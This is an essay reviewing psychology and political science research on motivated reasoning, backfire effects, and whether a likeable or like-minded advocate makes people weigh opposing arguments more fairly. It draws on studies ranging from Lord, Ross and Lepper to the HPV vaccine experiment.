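# Does engaging a likeable advocate of the opposing view reduce motivated reasoning?

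## The advice to find a likeable opponent, and what it would mean for it to work

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether one wants its conclusion to be true, for instance by holding an unwelcome study to a higher standard than a welcome one. One popular suggestion from writers on good judgement for reducing it is to find someone on the other side of a question whom one likes or respects, and to hear that person out. In the 2008 video *What is your counsel?*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told viewers to meet opponents in person as well as read their ideas, because "once we like people, we can take their ideas seriously".

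A fuller version comes from Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* (2021). Galef co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning and decision-making. She first assumed that people who learned about cognitive biases would reason better. As she explains in a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021), she came to think that the main obstacle was motivation, because people learn the names of the biases and then use them to accuse everyone else. So the book contrasts "soldier mindset", the motive to defend what you already believe or would like to believe, with "scout mindset", the motive to see what is there, whether or not it suits you.

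In a passage quoted by the economist Arnold Kling in *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*, Galef advises readers to seek out those who make it easier to be open to their arguments: "People you like or respect, even if you don't agree with them." These people should share some premise or core value with the reader, admit uncertainty and argue in good faith. At the end of her book, Galef suggests making a habit of this by finding an author, media outlet or other source with different views and a better than average chance of changing the reader's mind.

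Galef thinks most people who try to hear the other side choose the wrong people to listen to. The Gospel Coalition's *When Breaking Out of the Echo Chamber Doesn’t Stop Polarization* quotes her as saying that they end up with whoever picks a fight with them or with the other side's most popular figures. Those figures become popular by flattering their own side and mocking the other, so a liberal who watches Fox News comes away disliking conservatives more. Galef also cites a Twitter experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who paid Republicans and Democrats to follow accounts that carried opposing views, as Bail told Duke Today in *fighting online extremism* (2021).

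Galef's example of this advice working is Jerry Taylor, who used to go on talk shows for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, to argue that the threat of climate change was overblown. In her account, the conversation that finally changed his mind was with a fellow libertarian who had run a hedge fund. This man called climate change a non-diversifiable risk, the kind an investor cannot hedge against, and Taylor already thought in those terms. The story is weak evidence for the advice, partly because the investor brought a new argument as well as congenial company. Also, according to a review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Taylor started questioning his position during one of his debates with believers and then did more research. If so, he may well have been wavering before he met the investor.

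Galef partly acknowledges that last problem. In the Clearer Thinking interview, she says common ground has an emotional part, the feeling that this person is like me, and an intellectual part, which is that arguments someone like me finds compelling are more likely to compel me too. Only the emotional part has to do with liking, since a reader could get an argument that suits them from someone they dislike. Another version of her advice isolates the emotional part. In The Profile's *Julia Galef, the Rational Thinker Helping Us Update Our Beliefs*, she suggests that people who feel hostile towards an opponent imagine a respected friend or relative saying the same words, which changes the speaker but not the argument.

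People who give this advice often also suggest making the opponent's case oneself. A steelman is the strongest version of an opposing argument that one can construct. Galef does something similar when she argues with someone who is overstating their case, by looking for circumstances in which their claim would be true. Psychologists call anything opposed to a view a person already holds counter-attitudinal, and they call arguing for such a position, in speech or writing, counter-attitudinal advocacy. One way to check whether the exercise has succeeded is an ideological Turing test, in which someone states the opposing view and judges try to tell them apart from a real believer.

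### What motivated reasoning is

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished two kinds of motives people bring to a question. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Motivated reasoning, in the usual, narrower sense, is reasoning in which the directional goal outweighs the accuracy goal.

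In a 1987 experiment, Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. There was no such difference among men, whom the risk did not concern, or among women when the article described the risks as minor. The men are a useful comparison because they presumably held much the same prior beliefs about caffeine as the women but had no reason to want the article to be wrong.

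The coffee drinker thinks she is reasoning fairly. On Kunda's account, people believe what they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. The case is biased because they remember the facts and rules of inference that support it and fail to look for others. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. The need for a persuasive case also limits how far people can go in believing what they want. In a later study by Sherman and Kunda, people read a detailed account of research in which caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Those who found the result unwelcome rated the methods as less sound, but they still rated the stronger parts of the method above the weaker parts. So a person can follow an argument closely and respond to its quality while still being biased. Evidence that people listened carefully to a likeable advocate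 is therefore not enough to show that the advocate reduced their bias.

In Kunda's terms, Galef's advice looks like an attempt to weaken the directional goal, because people have less to defend when they are talking with a friend. That might work better than urging people to be accurate, which Kunda found unreliable. In one experiment she reviews, people who expected to have to justify their predictions thought harder but were misled more by irrelevant information.

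The pattern that researchers most often take as a sign of motivated reasoning is biased assimilation, which means rating evidence as stronger when it agrees with one's view. In the classic demonstration, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding the reverse. Each side found more fault with the methods of the study that contradicted its view.

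Such results are hard to interpret because people tend to believe what they want to be true. When they reject an unwelcome study, the reason could be what they wish or what they already believe. Some scepticism towards surprising claims is sensible. Someone who hears that a friend saw a polar bear in the Californian hills should doubt it, even if they don't care whether it's true. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats separating wishes from beliefs as one of the field's three main unsolved problems. It cites a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that asked people separately what they believed about a policy and whether they supported it. Both answers helped predict how harshly people judged a study of that policy, which suggests that wishes matter, though beliefs and wishes may still influence each other.

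*At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) pooled the experiments on American partisans and found an average correlation of 0.245 between people's politics and their judgments of political information. The bias was almost the same size in liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). Many of the experiments on remedies instead report a standardised effect, written d or SD, which is a difference measured in standard deviations, a standard measure of how much people vary. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, and a correlation of 0.245 corresponds to a d of about 0.5.

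For comparison, Tangen, Saeri and colleagues combined 41 randomised trials of educational training against cognitive biases of all sorts and found an improvement of g = 0.26 (g is a close relative of d). With an effect of that size, the average trained person does better than about 60% of untrained people, compared with 50% if training had no effect. Partisan bias is middling in size, and attempts to train biases away have had small effects. The figures for the two come from different tasks, though, so one cannot subtract the second from the first.

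### What "it worked" could mean

Suppose the coffee drinker spends an evening with a likeable advocate, say someone who gave up coffee for her health. Three things might change, and each could happen without the others. The coffee drinker might come to believe that coffee is bad for her. She might stop thinking of health campaigners as killjoys, even if she still believes coffee is harmless. Or she might become a fairer judge, scrutinising a study that finds coffee safe as closely as one that finds it harmful. Only this last change is debiasing, which means getting someone to judge evidence by its strength and not by whether its conclusion is welcome.

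Opinion change is the easiest outcome to measure, but the method still matters. Lord, Ross and Lepper asked participants how their views had shifted, and both sides reported becoming more extreme. That would be backfire, a shift further towards one's original view after meeting evidence against it. But *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* points out that the study did not measure participants' attitudes afterwards. Later researchers who did so did not find the polarisation, and if anything attitudes had moved slightly towards the middle.

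Affective polarisation is dislike of opponents, as distinct from disagreement with their views. *Interventions to Reduce Animosity* describes the usual measure, a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate how warm they feel towards a group. These ratings can change without anything else changing. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American adults discussed a political issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. A disagreeing chatbot from the participant's own party is roughly the opponent Galef recommends. Compared with an agreeing chatbot from the same party, it lowered affective polarisation by about 3 points from a starting average of 47.5, but it did not change participants' own positions.

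That 3-point drop is weak support for the advice, because participants had mainly cooled towards their own party and had not warmed much to the other one. A disagreeing chatbot from the opposing party lowered affective polarisation by almost exactly the same amount, though that result disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. At least four weeks later, neither effect on affective polarisation was detectable. Small, short-lived shifts are normal for this outcome. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pools 77 treatments and reports an average shift of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, decaying within two weeks.

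Galef wants people to judge evidence even-handedly, and her "selective skeptic test", which Astral Codex Ten describes, is a good informal way to check whether they do. The test is to ask how credible one would find the same evidence if it supported the other side. An experimenter can do something similar by giving people evidence of known quality that supports different sides. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* uses a method of this kind from signal-detection theory, which measures a person's ability to tell good evidence from bad separately from their tendency to favour one side. Participants who were good at telling the difference, and those who knew a lot about politics, still tended to favour their own side.

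Most experiments on hearing the other side measure opinions or dislike, and few measure motivated reasoning. Galef wants readers to see more accurately, but her rule tells them to choose a source by how likely it is to change their mind, which selects for changes in opinion. A source can be likely to change someone's mind because it is right or because it is charming. How far an unbiased person should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if its rival is true. The speaker's charm doesn't affect that ratio.

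Some experiments measure a fourth thing, openness, by asking people whether they would consider the other view. Openness comes before the three outcomes and need not lead to any of them. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) finds that rewording headlines from the other side's outlets makes readers more receptive to them. But the paper warns that this receptiveness may not lead to belief, and that the rewording lowers people's defences whether or not the story is accurate.

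### What "likeable" could mean

"Likeable" can mean at least three things, a warm manner, a shared background or shared values, so we need to say which one each study used. Anyone can adopt a warm manner, whatever they believe. Julia Minson, who studies disagreement at Harvard, teaches people to stress what they agree on. Her examples, in an extract published by the Harvard Gazette (2026), include opponents on abortion who both think parenting is hard work. A shared background means that the speaker belongs to the same party, religion or profession, for example. Shared values concern what the speaker cares about and argues from. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of making the case for climate policy to a conservative by talking about protecting God's creation. Taylor's investor had both the background and the values, which is one more reason we can't conclude much from his story.

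These versions have different effects. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, asked about 3,300 people in the United States and Britain to state a political position they cared about, and had a language model write a counterargument to it. They varied the tone, the use of evidence, the willingness to compromise and the party of the supposed author. A respectful tone made people more open to other views, as did using evidence instead of emotion, but sharing the reader's party did not. An author from the reader's own party somewhat reduced affective polarisation, while tone had no effect on it. No version changed people's positions on the issue. A disrespectful tone also led people to rate the arguments themselves as worse.

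Galef's list also includes admitting uncertainty and arguing in good faith. These traits may make a person pleasant to listen to, but they are also signs that the person is worth believing. If readers learn more from opponents who have them, the reason may be the opponents' reliability rather than their likeability.

### The rival views

There are five main positions on how people respond to opposing views. One is that opposing arguments backfire by strengthening people's existing views, although *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports little sign of this even with extreme news sites. Another is that good arguments move people by about the same amount whoever makes them, so looking for a likeable advocate is mostly wasted effort. Galef and Haidt hold that the advocate matters, because people are less defensive with someone they like and can then weigh the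 argument fairly. Critics reply that liking someone is itself a bias, which makes that person's weak arguments seem stronger. Others would skip the advocate and have people write the opposing case themselves, though *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* raises the possibility that people who consider the opposite just settle on an answer between their first answer and its opposite.

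## Whether opposing arguments harden people or move them

Most of the good evidence suggests that opposing arguments move people slightly towards the view being argued. One careful field experiment suggests the opposite, at least for Republicans on Twitter, and abusive arguments seem to be a real exception. If opposing arguments mostly strengthened people's existing views, hearing the other side would do harm by default, and choosing the right speaker might be the only way to prevent it.

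### The case that exposure hardens people

The idea that opposing arguments can backfire goes back at least to a 1944 study of American voters by Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, quote their remark that they had seen "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they read or heard and moved the opposite way. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues made the remark in passing while explaining why personal contact might persuade people better than the media do.

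The usual explanation for why opposing arguments harden people's views is that people search for objections and, in doing so, find new reasons to support their own side. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, credit the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge with bringing this account into the mainstream. In 2006 Taber and Lodge showed students at Stony Brook University impassioned arguments by real interest groups about affirmative action and gun control, and many of the students came away with stronger attitudes. Taber and Lodge thought other researchers had missed the effect by using materials too bland to provoke anyone.

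The most famous demonstration is the capital punishment experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48, half of them firmly for the death penalty and half firmly against. Each student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method produced the finding that the penalty deterred murder, so a general preference for one method could not explain how the students judged the studies.

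For each study, the students first read a card that gave only the result, and reported on a scale from −8 to 8 how their views had changed. Then they read about the method, along with criticisms and replies, judged how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, and again reported how their views had changed.

After reading only the results, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both said they had moved in the direction of the evidence. Supporters reported moving 1.3 points in favour after the result that supported their view and 0.7 points against after the one that contradicted it. Both groups hardened only after reading the details. Supporters said they had moved 0.7 points in favour after reading the methods and criticisms of the study that contradicted them, and opponents said they had moved 0.9 points against. Over the whole session, supporters reported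 a shift of 1.5 points in favour and opponents one of 1.7 points against. This fits the idea that people harden by arguing back, because a description of the method gives them much more to argue with than a bare result does.

Later before-and-after measurements failed to confirm these self-reports. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies of the same kind and also found polarisation in people's reports of how their views on capital punishment had changed. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that real polarisation does happen after people read mixed evidence, but not often. They distinguished it from a similar-looking change in which people who start out neutral take up a moderate position.

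The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group of students who read something else. Every student read both studies, so the experiment can't show what effect the evidence had.

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) avoided both problems and is the best evidence that exposure can harden people. In October 2017 the researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random portion of each group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and nonprofits on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the posts, which let the researchers check who was reading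 them. Everyone answered the same ten policy questions, on a seven-point scale, in the first survey and again at the end of the month.

Republicans who got the offer ended up 0.12 points (about 0.11 standard deviations) more conservative than Republicans who did not. Democrats who got it ended up 0.02 points more liberal, indistinguishable from no change.

The paper also gives a much larger figure, 0.60 points, for the 53 Republicans who answered every question about the posts correctly. This figure is calculated from the small shift in the whole group, so it isn't a second finding. The calculation credits the entire shift to those 53 people, on the assumption that the offer changed nobody else. That is hard to believe, because another 121 Republicans had read enough to answer some of the questions. The true effect of reading the posts is probably larger than 0.12 and well short of 0.60.

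Bail and colleagues could not tell why Republicans' views hardened, and could not rule out that the cause was seeing more political posts of any kind, or more posts by women and ethnic minorities. They also note that the accounts belonged to prominent people, who are more polarised than ordinary voters, and suggest that hearing from ordinary people or meeting face to face might work better. This fits Galef's view that most people listen to the wrong opponents, but the experiment did not test the kind of opponent she favours, so it cannot show that listening to them would have worked better.

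### The case that arguments move people a little

Guess and Coppock looked for backfire where it should occur in theory. They asked people for their views, then randomly assigned them to read evidence for a policy, evidence against it, or something neutral or mixed. If backfire is common, supporters of a policy who read evidence against it should end up more supportive than supporters who did not.

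One of their three experiments used updated versions of the 1979 materials. They recruited 683 people online who clearly supported or opposed capital punishment and gave each person two reports. Some people got two reports that the penalty reduced crime, some got two that it increased crime, and others got inconclusive reports or a mixture. Reading two favourable reports instead of two unfavourable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, with nearly the same effect on supporters and opponents. Support for the penalty itself moved less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.22 among opponents, but both groups moved towards the evidence.

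The people who got one report of each kind were in the same position as the Stanford students, and the researchers asked them the same questions. Supporters said they had become 2.6 points more in favour, and opponents said they had become 3.1 points more against. Each group also rated the report it agreed with as better research, by about three points. These results matched the Stanford results and were, if anything, stronger. But the experiment's random comparisons show that both sides moved with the evidence, so people seem to be poor at reporting how their own views change.

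This result also separates biased assimilation from backfire, which the backfire debate tends to conflate. The participants showed biased assimilation by rating the report they disliked lower, yet evidence of that kind still moved people like them toward the position it supported. People can judge an argument with bias and still give it some weight, so the rarity of backfire doesn't show that motivated reasoning is rare.

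The gun control experiment was a harder test because it took place about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, when gun control's supporters would be expected to resist opposing evidence. In June 2016, a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw graphs, supposedly from an academic article, relating gun laws to gun deaths and assaults. The evidence barely shifted their views on particular policies. But when they were asked simply whether they wanted stricter laws, evidence that such laws don't work lowered support among gun control's supporters by 7 or 8 percentage points, from 93%.

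In the remaining experiment, 1,170 people watched two short videos about the minimum wage and then said what it should be. The table compares how far people moved after two videos on the same side with how far they moved after one from each side.

| View beforehand | Two videos for a higher minimum wage | Two videos against |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | +$0.60 an hour | −$0.70 an hour |
| In between | +$1.51 | −$0.93 |
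| Supporters | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |

Every group moved in the direction the videos argued. The 60-cent rise among opponents is the least certain number in the table, but opponents also moved 0.77 points towards favouring an increase on a seven-point scale, and that result is solid. The two sides still remained far apart. Among people who had watched one video from each side, opponents wanted a minimum wage of about $7 and supporters about $12.

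Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of those were statistically significant. These estimates are averages, so a minority could have moved against the evidence even if the majority did not. Guess and Coppock tried to check this by looking at the spread of people's answers, which should widen if some people move the wrong way. The spread did not widen for gun control, and there was little sign that it did for capital punishment. It widened in part of the minimum wage experiment, though that could also happen if everyone moved in the same direction and some moved further than others.

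Even a clear case of backfire would not prove bias. Suppose a reader asks the other side's ablest advocate for their best argument and gets a feeble one. The reader might sensibly conclude that there isn't a better one and become surer of their own view, because an able advocate is more likely to offer a feeble argument if the advocate is wrong. Guess and Coppock argue more generally that correct probabilistic reasoning can produce almost any pattern of belief change, including backfire, depending on what people already believe about the source of the evidence.

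Evidence for backfire is also weak in research on false beliefs. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that corrections to mock news articles, such as one about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, strengthened the false belief in some of the people most committed to it. As Velez and Liu recount, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and could not reproduce the effect. Correcting a myth about vaccines made wary people less willing to get vaccinated in an initial study and in one later study, but not in a direct replication of the later one. A 2020 review concluded that backfire is either hard to produce in whole groups, specific to particular people and situations, or not real.

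None of this shows that arguments work regardless of who makes them. Guess and Coppock used older and younger presenters in their videos but did not test whether viewers' liking for the presenter mattered. The best support for this claim comes from a study, cited by Velez and Liu, in which Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand gave partisans persuasive messages and told some of them that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The messages worked about as well for them, so people did not simply follow their leader. However, the experiment did not vary who delivered the message.

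### Learning from a source people dislike

An experiment on cable news comes closer to testing the effect of the messenger. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and hardly any CNN. They recruited 763 viewers willing to watch some CNN for money. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, they paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead of Fox and left the other 459 alone.

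The payments ran from 31 August to 25 September 2020, during a presidential campaign, and the paid viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. They had to pass quizzes on the programmes to get their money. As Broockman and Kalla told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, the average viewer got 12.4 of 15 questions right, so they were paying attention. They were also a very unsympathetic audience for CNN. Some 92% called themselves Republicans, they had been watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and they had heard Trump attack CNN's honesty for years.

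Three days after the payments stopped, the paid viewers differed from the others on many questions of fact. According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), they were 10 percentage points less likely to believe that Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot, and 13 points less likely to expect Black Lives Matter activists to shoot many more officers if Biden won. They were also 11 points less likely to think that the president should prioritize containing violent protesters over the coronavirus. Washington Examiner's *All the news that partisans want to watch* also reports a 7-point rise in their support for voting by mail. Their ratings of Trump fell by 3 points on a feeling thermometer.

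The Fox News viewers who switched to CNN hardly changed their deeper commitments. They did not change party, their views on race, policing and climate change stayed much the same, and the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that two months later most of them had stopped watching CNN and the changes in their opinions had faded.

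The viewers came to trust Fox less, and in particular were more inclined to doubt that it would report something bad about Trump, but their opinion of CNN did not improve. The last finding matters most for the advice. Haidt claimed that once we like people we can take their ideas seriously, but these viewers took in a good deal from a source they still disliked.

This evidence is limited because viewers who watched more CNN also watched less Fox, so part of the change may have come from hearing less of their own side. Much of what they saw on CNN was also news rather than argument. Fox had said little about how badly the pandemic was going in the United States compared with elsewhere, and people may accept a fact they have never heard more easily than they give up a position they have defended for years.

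The viewers did not clearly become fairer either, because to some extent they had replaced one network's omissions with the other's. Broockman and Kalla found that both networks leave out stories that embarrass their own side. Kalla said on CNN that Fox had covered the Abraham Accords, the Trump administration's diplomatic agreements between Israel and Arab states, about fifteen times as much as CNN had. The paid viewers learned more facts that favored liberals about the stories CNN covered, and fewer facts that favored conservatives about the stories Fox covered.

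The return to Fox suggests that a likeable source could be useful even if liking the source doesn't make people more open-minded, because they might keep listening to someone they like without being offered $15 an hour.

### Extreme sources and hostile ones

A defender of the backfire view could object that CNN, a fairly mainstream outlet, is not provocative enough. Andreu Casas, Ericka Menchen-Trevino and Magdalena Wojcieszak addressed this objection in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*. For twelve days, they had liberals read political articles on Breitbart, The American Spectator and The Blaze, and conservatives read Mother Jones, Democracy Now and The Nation. Participants read one article every other day, submitted its link and wrote a short reaction. According to browsing records, they spent an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on each article, compared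 with 40 seconds on a typical news page.

The 505 people in the reading group did not become more extreme than the 279 in the control group on the economy, climate change, immigration, guns or Trump. Neither did people with strong party loyalties, although the researchers had predicted that they would. Republicans and Democrats responded alike, unlike in the Twitter experiment. Hostility towards people with opposing views rose slightly on a few measures, but those results disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

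This provocation was weaker than it sounds, because participants chose their own articles and on average rated the sites as fairly moderate, between 3 and 4 on a seven-point scale of extremity. A shift as small as the one on Twitter would also be near the limit of what a sample this size could detect. Still, other field experiments had similar results. Casas and his co-authors describe two. In one, Ro'ee Levy had Facebook users subscribe to outlets from the other side and found no effect on their policy views. In the other, having Fox News or HuffPost as a browser homepage for a month did not polarise people.

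The result for Republicans on Twitter is the exception. The difference could be chance, or reading two dozen posts a day from the other side's politicians and pundits could be a different experience from reading an article. Twitter was also known for nastiness, but Bail's team did not test whether the tone of the posts made the difference.

Velez and Liu did test tone, and their study also addressed the best remaining objection to the sceptics of backfire, which was that researchers had nearly always chosen the issues themselves. Many people do not care much about gun control, for example, even when it is in the news, and according to the theory, people defend the beliefs they care about most. So Velez and Liu asked participants to name an issue that mattered deeply to them and state their position. They then had GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, write arguments against that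 position.

Participants held their beliefs strongly. In the first of the five experiments, they rated their certainty at 97 out of 100 on average. In the second, 76% had held their position for more than four years.

Participants in these two experiments read four short arguments that were all on their side, all against it, or evenly split. The researchers told some of them not to worry about accuracy and to think about what each argument meant to them given their existing beliefs, which should encourage motivated reasoning. Participants did show signs of bias. In the first experiment, 25% of the responses to opposing arguments disparaged them, compared with 9% of the responses to supporting ones. But, as with capital punishment, people's positions did not harden in either experiment. Where anything changed, participants became slightly less certain.

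In the third experiment, about 2,000 people read either an unrelated text or a full paragraph expressing strong but civil disagreement with their position. The paragraph weakened their agreement with that position by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.26 standard deviations, but did not affect how certain they said they were. Agreement weakened more among people who knew more about politics, the opposite of what Taber and Lodge's theory predicts.

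Velez and Liu then told the model to write emotionally charged paragraphs that directly attacked what the person had said. Someone who wanted free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. They also replaced their measures, because a person who is already 97% certain can hardly become more certain. They now asked how willing people were to defend their position in public, for example in a speech, and how much they would sacrifice for it.

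With these changes, the attack did harden people. Among the 2,017 people in the fourth experiment, those who read it became more willing to defend their position (by 0.19 points) and to make sacrifices for it (by 0.18 points). The fifth experiment, with 1,922 people, compared the attack with a civil argument and an unrelated text, using the new questions throughout. The attack again made people more willing to make sacrifices (by 0.20 points), but it did not affect their willingness to defend their position. The civil argument reduced that willingness by 0.22 points.

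Velez and Liu conclude that opposing arguments polarise people only when they are vitriolic. This is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. Only one of the two signs of hardening appeared twice. On that measure, the civil argument also produced a small increase of 0.09 points, which was not statistically significant, and the gap between this and the vitriolic argument's 0.20 is not much larger than the uncertainty in either number. The contrast is clearer for willingness to defend a position, but only because the civil argument softened people and the attack did not.

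The new questions may have measured anger as well as conviction. Someone who has just read an insult may be keener to stand up and argue without being any surer that they are right. Velez and Liu themselves suggest that people may reply in the tone others use with them. Either way, it seems wise to avoid abusive opponents. The experiment on online debate by Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen supports this, since people rated arguments as worse when the tone was disrespectful.

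### The same argument from a different speaker

Researchers can study the argument and the speaker separately more easily with AI, because they can keep the chatbot the same and change what people know about it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), support for a policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 among people who talked to a chatbot labelled as AI, and by 12.6 points among people who talked to it without the label. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did make it less persuasive, so people take some account of who is speaking, or at least of the speaker's motives. But the AI label did not change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether liking matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) uses 18,978 conversations to compare AI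 with human persuaders, including four world champion debaters. The AI was more persuasive, which suggests that a persuasive advocate need not be a person, though its manner may have helped as well as its content. Large shifts in a survey may also mean little in ordinary life, as the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests.

Insults can harden people, but an opposing argument can move them without coming from someone they like. In Velez and Liu's experiments, the alternative to an insult was a civil paragraph from no named person, and it was enough to weaken some of people's most firmly held views. The Fox viewers changed their minds about matters of fact without coming to like CNN. A reader who avoids abusive opponents may therefore already have most of the benefit that Galef promises from likeable ones. None of these experiments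 on hardening tested whether likeability adds anything, which would require giving people the same argument from a civil stranger and from someone they like.

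## The case for an advocate the reader likes

The usual explanation of why a likeable advocate should help starts from identity. Carpenter and Cruz (2026) give a clear version of it in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*. Some beliefs and loyalties are part of how people see themselves and give them some of their self-esteem. When someone from the other side argues against such a belief, the people who hold it feel attacked, and rejecting the argument is a way to defend themselves. If the speaker shares the listener's identity, the same argument no longer feels hostile, because it comes from someone who has that identity and holds the opposing view.

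A hunter who has owned guns all his life may hear a criticism of people like him when a campaigner from the city says the law should make owners lock their guns in a safe. He may hear just a point about gun storage if another hunter says the same thing.

If this account is right, speakers who share the listener's identity should be more persuasive because listeners feel some kinship with them. The effect should be largest among people who care most about that identity, since they have the most to protect. This last prediction is especially useful because it helps distinguish the account from a simpler one, in which people use shared values as a shortcut for deciding whom to trust, whether or not they feel threatened.

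### The HPV vaccine experiment

*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2010) provides the most striking evidence for a like-minded advocate. HPV is a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. After American health officials recommended vaccinating all girls at 11 or 12, women's groups campaigned for schools to require the vaccine, and conservative religious groups campaigned against the requirement.

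Kahan and his co-authors described people's values using two scales from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, one running from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. They expected hierarchical individualists to worry most about the vaccine, because a compulsory programme seemed to condone sex outside traditional norms and overrode personal choice. They expected egalitarian communitarians to worry least.

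The participants were 1,538 American adults who had already completed a questionnaire about their values. They answered seven questions about the HPV vaccine's risks and benefits, which the researchers combined into a score from 1 to 4, with higher scores for more perceived risk. One group of 254 answered after reading only a short introduction. Another 252 first read two short arguments from unnamed policy experts. The expert in favour stressed that the vaccine protected against the types of HPV behind 70% of the cancers the virus causes. The expert against stressed the other 30%, possible side effects, and the risk that vaccinated girls would feel safe enough to have unprotected sex.

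The remaining 1,032 people read the same two arguments, each with a photograph of its supposed author and a list of his books. The researchers invented four authors. The hierarchical individualist had written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*. His opposite, the egalitarian communitarian, had written *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. The other two had mixed values. One defended workplace equality on free-market grounds, and the other attacked both women's liberation and selfishness. All four were white men, which kept race and sex from affecting the results. The researchers had asked other people to guess how each man would answer the values questionnaire, and adjusted the photographs and titles until the four men came across as clearly different.

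Chance decided which expert made which argument, so there were twelve possible pairings. To compare them, the researchers worked out how close each participant was to each expert. Since everyone had a position on both scales, they could treat the scales as a map and measure the straight-line distance:

distance = √[(difference in hierarchy)² + (difference in individualism)²]

They then calculated an "affinity" score by taking the participant's distance from the expert who favoured the vaccine and subtracting their distance from the expert who opposed it. Someone 2 points from the first expert and half a point from the second would score 1.5, meaning that their values were closer to the opponent's. Each extra point of affinity was associated with a 0.19 rise in perceived risk, after adjusting for the participant's own values.

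The table shows the estimated risk scores for the two groups furthest apart in their expected views.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments from unnamed experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each group's like-minded expert argues for its usual view | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both experts equally close to the reader | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
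| Each group's like-minded expert argues against its usual view | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

Balanced arguments from unnamed experts drove the groups apart, which the researchers attributed to biased assimilation. The gap was even wider when the experts argued the sides people would expect. When the experts swapped sides, the gap shrank to 0.16, the same as among people who had read no arguments. But both groups saw more risk in the vaccine than those people did, so they had not returned to their starting views.

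These numbers are less certain than they look. Every figure in the table is an estimate from a regression, a formula fitted to the data, rather than the average score of a real group. The first two rows estimate the scores of someone whose values are moderately far from average on both scales. The third and fifth rows do the same, but also set affinity to its most extreme values. Only one pairing in twelve gave any particular participant the full swap, so the last row depends heavily on a line fitted to everybody else. The formula also assumes that affinity affects everyone equally, which is why the swap appears to move the two groups by almost the same amount, 0.34 and 0.33 points. Those figures therefore can't be used to judge whether one group was more open than the other. The fall in the gap from 0.83 to 0.16 has a standard error of 0.24, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from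 0.2 to 1.1.

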